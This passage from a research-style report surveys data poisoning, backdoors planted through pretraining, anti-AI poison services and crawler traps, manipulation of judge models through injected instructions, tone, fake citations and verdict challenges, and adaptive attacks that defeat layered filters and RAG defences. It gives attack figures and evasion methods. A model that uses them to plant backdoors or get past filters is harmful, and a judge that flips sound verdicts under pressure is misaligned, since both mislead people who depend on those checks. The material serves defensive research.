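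Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, don't get into the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the advertisements. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that the program that extracts text can't read, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

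Comments could be kept out in a similar way. Graf and colleagues suggest that the extraction program drop them or send them through a stricter filter. They also propose giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find text that users have recently added. All three measures are based on where the text came from, so they would affect true comments as well as false ones.

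### How much planted text is enough?

Even a survival rate of 0.13% can matter, because an attacker may not need to control a large share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small fixed number of documents can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it reads a certain trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

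Researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

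At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the data. At 0.03%, the attacker would have to try more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues consider such numbers feasible for automated posting.

However, the two studies tested different kinds of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data without filtering them, and much of each document was random gibberish. The comments in the HALFLIFE test were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor, or that 250 documents containing that much gibberish would pass a quality filter.

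Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes most gibberish. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, a trigger phrase attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%, and claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is meant to keep a page's claims, so it can't be expected to remove false ones.

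Changing a model's opinion may take more text than planting a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models then preferred the favoured brand. The smallest amount they tried was 0.001% of the training text, which for their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the HALFLIFE test. This raised that model's preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 63.7%.

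### Whether later training removes the effect

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers fine-tune a model before releasing it. This means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations and measured the preference again. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the favoured brand than a clean model of the same size did. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text.

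| Parameters | Dialogue format, before | Dialogue format, after | Plain text, before | Plain text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same in models of every size. Afterwards, it was much weaker in the larger models, and plain text no longer had an effect on the largest. This is encouraging because plain text is the hardest format for a filter to detect. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the test covered only mild preferences between three pairs of companies.

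Backdoors seem to last longer. Godey and colleagues planted harmless triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. They scattered 25,600 examples of each trigger through 2 to 4 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 99% of the time in the one with 24 billion. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

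Fine-tuning can even bring out a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters, giving it 32 tries at each test. The backdoor worked in 0.2% of tests after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 20.0% after subsequent reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Perhaps the model couldn't carry out the planted behaviour until fine-tuning had taught it to act as an agent. These figures come from a single training run in which 0.1% of 100 billion tokens were poisoned, over 200 times as much poison as in the 250 documents.

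The difference may exist because ordinary fine-tuning examples can change how a model answers comparison questions in general, but seldom contain an attacker's trigger phrase. If so, developers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor they don't know about.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Some people already deliberately publish bad text for AI crawlers. Poison Fountain, an online service launched in December 2025, generates text and code with intentional errors. Website owners who object to AI companies taking their content can forward crawlers' requests to it. Other owners use crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages to keep a crawler busy.

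For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August. Three researchers checked a sample of 164 code files and 158 texts by hand. They found false statements, broken logic or misused software functions in 66.5% of the code files and 69.6% of the texts. In one code file, the instructions for handling missing and existing data were swapped, and one text reported on a baseball team that doesn't exist.

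They then ran all the Poison Fountain code through the filters of StarCoder2, a public project that trains models to write code. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain files that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before, so the filters were about as likely to remove sound files as defective ones. This is because they check a file's form, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code follows the grammar of its programming language. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web crawls, so the result matters only if somebody uploads the bad code there.

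The results for text varied much more. The table shows the share of each kind of text that passed the pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older Google dataset. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
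| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

FineWeb's pipeline rejected most of Poison Fountain, but it also rejected most of the genuine documentation. Both contain many numbers and symbols, and most of the rejections came from a single rule that requires most words to contain a letter. Two of the pipelines kept a smaller share of the unfiltered pages than of Poison Fountain, mainly because only 28% of those pages were in English. DCLM's pipeline is very strict overall and kept only 1.2% of a sample from FineWeb.

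The quality classifiers scored Poison Fountain's texts higher than ordinary web pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave them an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of them above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored them well because most are written like technical documentation, which looks educational.

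The traps produce text that makes little sense, and the pipelines removed most of it. But pages from a blogger's trap survived FineWeb's pipeline 69% of the time and C4's 64% of the time, because they were laid out more like ordinary articles. Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier research that are known to change a model's behaviour. In every pipeline, the poisoned texts had a survival rate within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for their clean originals.

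Some of this material has already reached public data. Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contain 564 different documents from three of these sources: 495 from a Nepenthes site, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. But Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page in the two crawls they searched, which hold more than 443 million FineWeb documents. One sentence on the page starts with a baseball team playing the Dutch and ends "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter correctly classified the page as English, with a confidence score of 98.5%.

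The finding matters more as a test of the filters than as evidence of harm to models. It shows that text written to be wrong can pass through every stage of a real pipeline, but the researchers didn't train any models on the material. A single nonsensical page among hundreds of millions won't noticeably harm a model. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are far fewer than 250, and they contain scattered errors instead of one repeated lesson.

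Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for such sources in public announcements, since people had disclosed all three on Reddit. A blocklist could then exclude the addresses regardless of what their pages contain. It would miss a website that forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain without announcing it, because the bad text would appear under the website's own address.

### Judge models on fine-tuning data

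Fine-tuning sets often contain only a few thousand examples, so a developer can have a judge model read every one. This should work better than a small classifier that reads the start of each page, but the judge can only catch examples with signs of false or poisoned text that it can recognise.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a judge on a crowdsourced set of mathematics questions and answers. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned examples were designed to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions, and they contained no false claims. The judge assessed whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe, protected private information and respected the model's safeguards.

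The judge caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly less than the 2% in the whole set, so it did no better than picking examples at random. The best of three anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag exceptions, caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples when it read only the answers, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. But the researchers had set it to flag 2% of the examples, matching the true share of poison, which a real developer wouldn't know. In most other configurations, the anomaly detectors caught nothing.

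*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter's success depends heavily on the attack. The researchers used GPT-5.1-mini to flag poisoned examples. It caught every example of a crude backdoor that used a strange trigger word, but also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples. Against a subtle attack meant to make a model favour a certain person, country or religion, it caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what it was promoting. Models trained on the remaining data still picked up the preference.

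The subtle attack is harder to carry out than you would expect from these rates, because every example in the training set was poisoned in the main tests, and the effect depended on the poisoned share. An outsider who contributes a few examples to a large collection would have much less influence than someone who supplies the whole dataset.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that selecting fine-tuning examples by quality removes many openly harmful ones but keeps some poisoned ones that look harmless and make the model more willing to comply with dangerous requests.

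Judge models are also poor at finding plain errors. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale. A developer could catch some of these defects without a judge model by running the code or checking that the functions it calls exist.

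Poisoning that no filter can find in the data may still be detectable in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 review the answers. GPT-5 found something odd in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. The method was much less effective on models that showed the planted preference only after a trigger, because the questions didn't contain the trigger.

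## How can the judge model itself be manipulated?

Anyone who writes a text can try to influence the judge model that screens it. The judge may follow an instruction in the text, respond to its style instead of its content, or overlook a bad passage among good ones. It may also change its verdict when someone challenges it, and an attacker may find an occasional mistake by submitting many versions. Signatures don't prevent any of this, because the attacker is the text's genuine author.

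Most of the evidence comes from studies of judges that grade other models' answers. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey of judge security and kept 45, of which only eight study attacks on the judge. They left out most preprints, so they probably missed some recent work. Six of the eight studies manipulate the judge through the text it reads, and the other two through its training data or grading criteria. Hardly any tested a judge that screens web pages, so some of the findings apply to web filters only by analogy.

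### Instructions aimed at the judge

A judge may follow an instruction in the text it is screening, as GPT-4 did when screening Das and colleagues' email. This is the weakness that most clearly also applies to web text.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges. The current version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. For each task, such as translating a passage or summarising code, the researchers take a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one. The attacker can change only the poor answer, which the judge either scores from 1 to 10 or compares with the reference. Eight attacks make fixed changes, such as adding a ready-made passage. The other seven search for text that sways the judge, some using the judge's scores as feedback.

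The most effective attack combined several simple ones. In a translation test with four judges, it raised the poor answer's score in 95% of cases and kept the judge from choosing the reference in 51% of comparisons. Both figures probably overstate the danger to a filter. The 95% figure counts any increase, however small, after an adjustment for changes in the answer's quality. The 51% figure comes from showing each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail to choose the reference 50% of the time.

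Attacks raised GPT-5's scores 83% of the time, but by an average of about 1.2 points out of 10. A shift that small gets a text past a filter only if its score was already close to the threshold. GPT-OSS-120B was more vulnerable, and one attack raised its scores by an average of 8.6 points.

The judge's prompt template, the fixed wording that explains its role and how to answer, also makes a large difference. The table shows how often four judges failed to choose the reference answer with each of three widely used templates, averaged over three attacks.

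| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% | 43% |

Al Masoud and colleagues give RobustJudge's totals as seven defences and 12 models, apparently from an earlier version. They also report that the template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. In the table, Llama's results differ by 42 points. No template was safest for every judge, since Arena-Hard gave Llama its best result and Mistral its worst. An operator who replaces the judge model should therefore test the template again, and this likely applies to web filters too. These four judges are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

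Li and colleagues also built their own template by changing one part at a time and keeping whichever version best resisted an attack. Mistral's failure rate fell to 18% and Qwen's to 4%. But OpenChat, the judge they had used to develop the template, failed 6% of the time, more often than with Arena-Hard.

### Separating the text from the instructions

The obvious remedy is to show the judge where the untrusted text begins and ends. Li and colleagues tested this and seven other defences on translations. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded. For the first four defences below, the last column gives the share of harmless texts that the filter accepted, and for the others it gives a measure of how well the defence preserved the judge's ordinary scores.

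| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Reject statistically odd text | 28% | 43% |
| Reject text with an odd stretch | 22% | 40% |
| Ask another language model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Split the text into different tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Put markers around the text | 61% | 93% |
| Warn the judge about manipulation | 62% | 93% |
| Repeat the judge's instructions after the text | 64% | 92% |
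| Use separate fields for instructions and text | 60% | 84% |

Unlike the rest of the first four, splitting the text into different tokens rejects nothing, so its 30% also refers to the judge's scores.

Markers, warnings and repeated instructions didn't reduce the attacks at all. Separate fields worked slightly better than the table suggests, because about 66% of attacks succeeded in that defence's own comparison run. The defences that stopped most attacks also disrupted ordinary judging. Asking another model to look for attacks was the best compromise, but that model rejected a third of harmless texts. The percentages may differ for web pages, but Shi and colleagues also found that markers gave an agent little protection.

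Current judges resist simple attacks much better than earlier ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) took 300 pairs of answers and added a note to the wrong answer in each, vouching for it to the evaluator. Each judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, probably because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. But the note had fixed wording that wasn't adapted to these judges. The same note reversed 77% of correct verdicts for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, so an operator who chooses a small judge to save money may lose most of this protection.

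Another proposed remedy is a fixed output format. Decision models can only give probabilities as answers to set questions about a text. In Subramanian's test of 14 such models, the same note reversed between 0% and 49% of correct verdicts. The format may help small models, since the note reversed only 32% of correct verdicts from a decision model built on the same base as Qwen3.5-4B. A fixed format also lets the surrounding program reject any output that isn't a valid verdict, but it doesn't prevent a hostile text from changing "unsafe" to "safe", because both are valid.

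### Style, length and claimed authority

Good texts in a judge's training examples often share a style, so the judge may treat that style as evidence of quality. In Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better of two answers in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed 58% to 91% of verdicts from judges that generate text. Most of the rewrites kept the original content, according to checks by two models, and excluding the rest barely changed the results.

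Length had a smaller effect. The accuracy of these judges fell by 9 to 19 percentage points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. But two decision models that had lost 13 and 26 points lost nothing when they could compare each answer with a reference. A filter could similarly compare a page about a camera with the manufacturer's manual. This works only if the question has a definite answer and the reference is correct. On a set of tasks about following precise instructions, one model's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

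Surface cues also affect web filters, since pages rewritten in encyclopedia style received higher scores. The effect of tone is less certain to carry over, because Subramanian's judges compared two answers, while a filter usually scores one page. If it does, a calm but false page could score higher than an angry but accurate product complaint.

Inserting symbols into harmful text can change how the judge splits it into tokens, making the harm harder to detect. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which ten judges detected about 12% less harmful content on average after this change, and one judge's detection rate fell from 72% to 3.5% in one test. The operator can remove such symbols before judging, although this may also remove legitimate characters.

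### Irrelevant material around the text

A judge that gives a whole page one score may not notice that part of the page doesn't belong. The most direct evidence for web text comes from *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025), which inserted random, unrelated sentences into relevant passages and asked two judges to score each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave 53% of the altered passages a perfect score and 98% at least a 2. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave 23% a perfect score. Adding a second unrelated sentence didn't lower GPT-4o's scores.

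A high score is partly defensible, because the judges were asked to rate relevance, not to find unwanted text, and a passage with one stray sentence may still answer the query. But search systems commonly use judges this way, so a relevance score can't serve as a safety check. The judges were much better at rejecting keyword stuffing, where someone adds the search terms to an unrelated passage. GPT-4o gave at most 0.2% of those passages a perfect score.

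Tamber and Lin also tried trained classifiers and a more careful prompt for GPT-4o, but neither reliably detected the inserted sentences, especially on unfamiliar subjects. An operator could have the judge assess each passage or comment separately, so that a sound article can't raise the score of a false comment below it. This seems promising, but Tamber and Lin didn't test it, and the judge would still need evidence that the comment was false.

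Padding can also make scores erratic. Li and colleagues added irrelevant text to one flawed answer and submitted it to PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. The overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the length changed. The more advanced version of the service gave about 1 at some lengths and 8 at another. This was a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

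### Pressure to change a verdict

A model that can correct its mistakes in conversation may also abandon a correct verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers, then challenged their verdicts. The challenges expressed doubt, claimed that experts disagreed, or gave reasons for preferring the other answer. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall, rising to 74% when the challenge claimed expert authority. Only 1% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider.

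In that test, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to support without regard to the first verdict, and 19% of verdicts changed. The 19% figure is a fairer estimate for a challenger who doesn't know the verdict, but an attacker trying to reverse a rejection does know it.

In the first test, 64% of the changes that the researchers could compare with human preferences made the verdict worse. The judges' stated confidence was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, so it gave little warning. Both judges are 2024 models, and the study doesn't show whether newer models resist manipulation better.

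This weakness is likely to matter if an agent can argue with its filter or a publisher can appeal. It doesn't affect a filter that reads a page once and returns a verdict, because the page's author can't reply. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a specific error before it changes a verdict, and keeping the first and revised verdicts separate. An operator could also send an appeal to a new judge that hasn't seen the argument, but none of these remedies has been tested.

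### Texts unlike those used to validate the judge

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of texts, but its accuracy may be much lower on other texts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five methods of attack to collect four language models' responses to harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 responses as harmful or harmless, and the study compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges.

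The judges did only slightly better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy depended on which model had written the response and how the attacker had obtained it. For example, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. For one judge, the researchers calculated the probability that a harmful response would score higher than a harmless one. On Llama's responses, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

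The test was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, which the judges would probably have classified correctly. But the judge in a typical screening pipeline also receives only the doubtful cases. The accuracy figures apply to harmful answers and won't transfer to web pages, but an operator should still measure a judge's accuracy on the pages that reach it, including pages from unfamiliar sites and in other languages.

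### Repeated attempts

Even a judge with a low error rate will eventually pass a bad text if an attacker can try often enough. If each attempt has a probability f of passing and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing (f = 2%), the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is 64%. Judges usually give the same verdict on the same text, so the attacker has to vary it. Similar versions may fail for the same reason, so the real probability could be lower than 64%.

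*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how such errors accumulate. One attack makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors. It had mainly found harmless responses that the judge misclassified.

In that study, the error was to call a harmless response harmful, while the concern for a web filter is calling a hostile page safe. In both cases, more attempts make an error more likely, and an attacker can easily publish many versions of a page. The researchers recommend collecting several positive verdicts before declaring an attack successful. A filter could similarly count rejections by source and hold back new pages from a site that has already had many rejected. Withholding scores and explanations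 would also give the attacker less feedback. Neither precaution would help much if the attacker could run a copy of the judge privately.

### Trained judges and panels of judges

Training a model specifically as a judge can make it much less likely to accept nearly empty answers as correct. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, accepted such answers in up to 80–90% of cases, probably because they solved the problem themselves instead of checking the answer. Judges trained on similar answers labelled as wrong almost never made this mistake. The weakness may matter less for web filters, which usually assess a page without solving a problem first.

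Training a model as a judge doesn't make it robust to attacks in general. In RobustJudge, attacks succeeded about 76% of the time against both general-purpose models and models trained as judges, and they raised the trained judges' scores more than the general-purpose models' scores. Attackers can also poison a judge's training data. In a study that Al Masoud and colleagues cite, poisoning 1% of the data roughly tripled the scores the judge gave to the attacker's texts.

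A panel of judges can outvote a member that an attacker has fooled. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested panels of different models as judges. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge, and 19.3% of the time against a panel of seven. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a weak judge. However, an earlier study by Maloyan and a colleague, as summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, found success rates of 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the panel was probably also harder to attack than a good single judge. Most of these models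 are now old, and a panel of seven requires seven times as many judge calls as a single judge.

The benefit of using several judges depends on them making different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. It also measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. For three of the judges, this was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases. Using models from different developers may reduce this overlap in errors, but it can't help much if every judge relies on the same poisoned evidence.

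## Do several filters together stop an attacker who knows them?

In tests, attackers who knew the filters usually got past them, even when several ran one after another. Many operators use several so that a later filter can catch what an earlier one misses. This works well if the filters make different mistakes, but in tests they have often made the same ones. Combining checks that use different evidence has worked better, as has limiting what a text can do after it passes the filters.

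### When errors multiply

Suppose three filters each miss 20% of hostile texts. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of hostile texts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the same texts fool every filter, 20% still get through, and the second and third filters add nothing. An operator who knows only the three miss rates can't tell which case applies.

For two filters, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that passes both:

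p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 20%, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. That is 4% if their misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 12% if ρ = 0.5.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared the actual miss rates of paired filters with the rates expected if their errors were independent. The filters in this test screened actions that an AI agent proposed, such as deleting a database, and should have blocked 560 of them. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and a judge model missed 10.5%. Together, they missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Two judge models that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%.

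Rules and judges probably fail on different actions because rules match patterns while judges interpret the text. Yang couldn't formally establish that their errors were independent, and no attacker was trying to fool them. Independent errors also help little if one filter is poor. The rules weren't written for cloud services, and on a set of actions involving those services they missed 53%.

Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's overall misses by a fifth, but any three of the four judges would have stopped every action the new rules caught.

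Adding more judges has a similar problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to accept a wrong answer if they would have given the same one.

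Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layered defences against an attacker who knew about them. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model produce harmful content. One defence, a judge model trained for safety, provided most of the protection. It let through 3% of harmful requests by itself, and all seven together let through 2%.

The researchers then removed that judge. When they attacked the other six defences separately, 47% of the requests got past all six. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five lowered that rate by only about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. The protected model, Vicuna-7B, is small and dates from 2023, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

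### Three stages against a fixed attack

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a three-stage defence against false documents in a search-based system. They expected the stages to fail independently because each examines something different.

The first stage checks each document separately before it enters the collection. It looks for repetitive wording and for patterns typical of planted texts, and rejects any document that scores 0.5 or more. The design also includes a check for documents unlike the rest of the collection, but that check was inactive in the tests.

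The second stage gives each retrieved document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The provenance value comes from a list of sources. Consistency measures how many words the document shares with the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the retriever's score. Relevance has the lowest weight because it is the easiest of the three for an attacker to raise. The system drops documents that score below 0.35.

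In the third stage, three models from different developers (Anthropic's Claude, Mistral Small and Meta's Llama 3.2) each answer the question from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes one more vote.

Mohanty and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two standard sets, planting five texts and retrieving five documents for each question. The fixed attack used the original PoisonedRAG texts. The adaptive attacker changed only the formatting of the false passages. It had no access to the retriever and no automated search for better wording.

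| Questions | Attacker | Success without defence | Success with all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

Nearly all the protection against the fixed attack came from the first stage, which blocked planted texts for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions. A single pattern gave each planted text a score of exactly 0.5, the minimum for rejection. The new formatting removed that pattern, and all 500 texts passed the first stage. The same happened with 500 texts for a third set, MS MARCO.

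The filters gave no measurable protection against this attacker on either dataset. The defended system did six percentage points worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions, and the difference on HotpotQA was too small to be meaningful.

### Why the later stages failed together

The second and third stages evaluate the retrieved documents as a group, so an attacker who controls enough of the group can defeat both. Planted texts that support the same false answer share many words, which raises their consistency scores.

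Suppose a genuine document has scores of 0.5 for provenance, 0.3 for consistency and 0.6 for relevance. Its trust score is 0.225 + 0.105 + 0.12 = 0.45. A planted document with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.045 + 0.315 + 0.16 = 0.52, so it ranks higher despite its poor provenance. If the three models then disagree, the third stage discards the least trusted documents, which in this case are the genuine ones, and repeats the vote on the rest.

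The provenance scores in the tests were unrealistically helpful, because a real system wouldn't know which documents were poisoned. The researchers had labelled the planted documents as poisoned, so those documents scored 0.1 for provenance, while ordinary documents scored 0.5.

Planted documents began to get higher consistency scores than genuine ones when they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the score to work until planted documents were a majority. The threshold was higher on MS MARCO because its genuine passages are short web extracts that share a lot of standard wording. The researchers proposed a formula to predict the threshold, but it failed on MS MARCO, so an operator would have to measure the threshold for each collection.

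Search settings can also push a system past the threshold. Large collections use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index. At the fastest setting tested, the search missed so many genuine documents that one planted text could make up about 26% of the results, instead of the expected 20%.

To study the last two stages more closely, the researchers chose how many of the five documents were planted. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, with agreement measured from 0 to 1.

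| Planted documents | Attack success | Agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

Agreement among the models fell when they read a mix of genuine and planted documents, because some models followed the planted ones and others didn't. It was highest when every document was planted and almost every answer was wrong. The models came from three developers but read the same documents, so their agreement mainly showed that the documents agreed. On several questions, the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it gave the right answer or pointed out a contradiction.

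The vote also caused errors when nobody was attacking. The models sometimes worded the same fact differently, and the system treated this as disagreement and discarded a genuine document on 11 of the 100 questions. Mohanty and colleagues now think it is better to base a vote on separate answers from each passage, as RobustRAG does, than on answers from different developers' models.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

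TriShieldRAG's first stage may have been badly designed, but researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations found a similar pattern across 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

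Four of the 12 were detectors that screen text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the classifier that Li and Liu had retrained to reduce false alarms. Attacks also got past DataSentinel, which uses a model deliberately made easy to distract. Two of the defences change the prompt, one of them by putting markers around text. Against these two, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed attack to over 95% with an adaptive one.

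Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem, since their attacks still worked against combinations of them. Many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously hostile, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have rejected many more harmless texts.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents that read outside content. After the attacker adapted, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. A trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones.

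The study used 100 test cases and two small models, and the attacker had full access to both the agent and its defences. Without any defence, the original attacks had succeeded against one of the agents 9% of the time. The adapted attacks must have overcome that agent's own resistance as well as the filters, so their success rates don't show how much each filter contributed.

### How much filters cost an attacker

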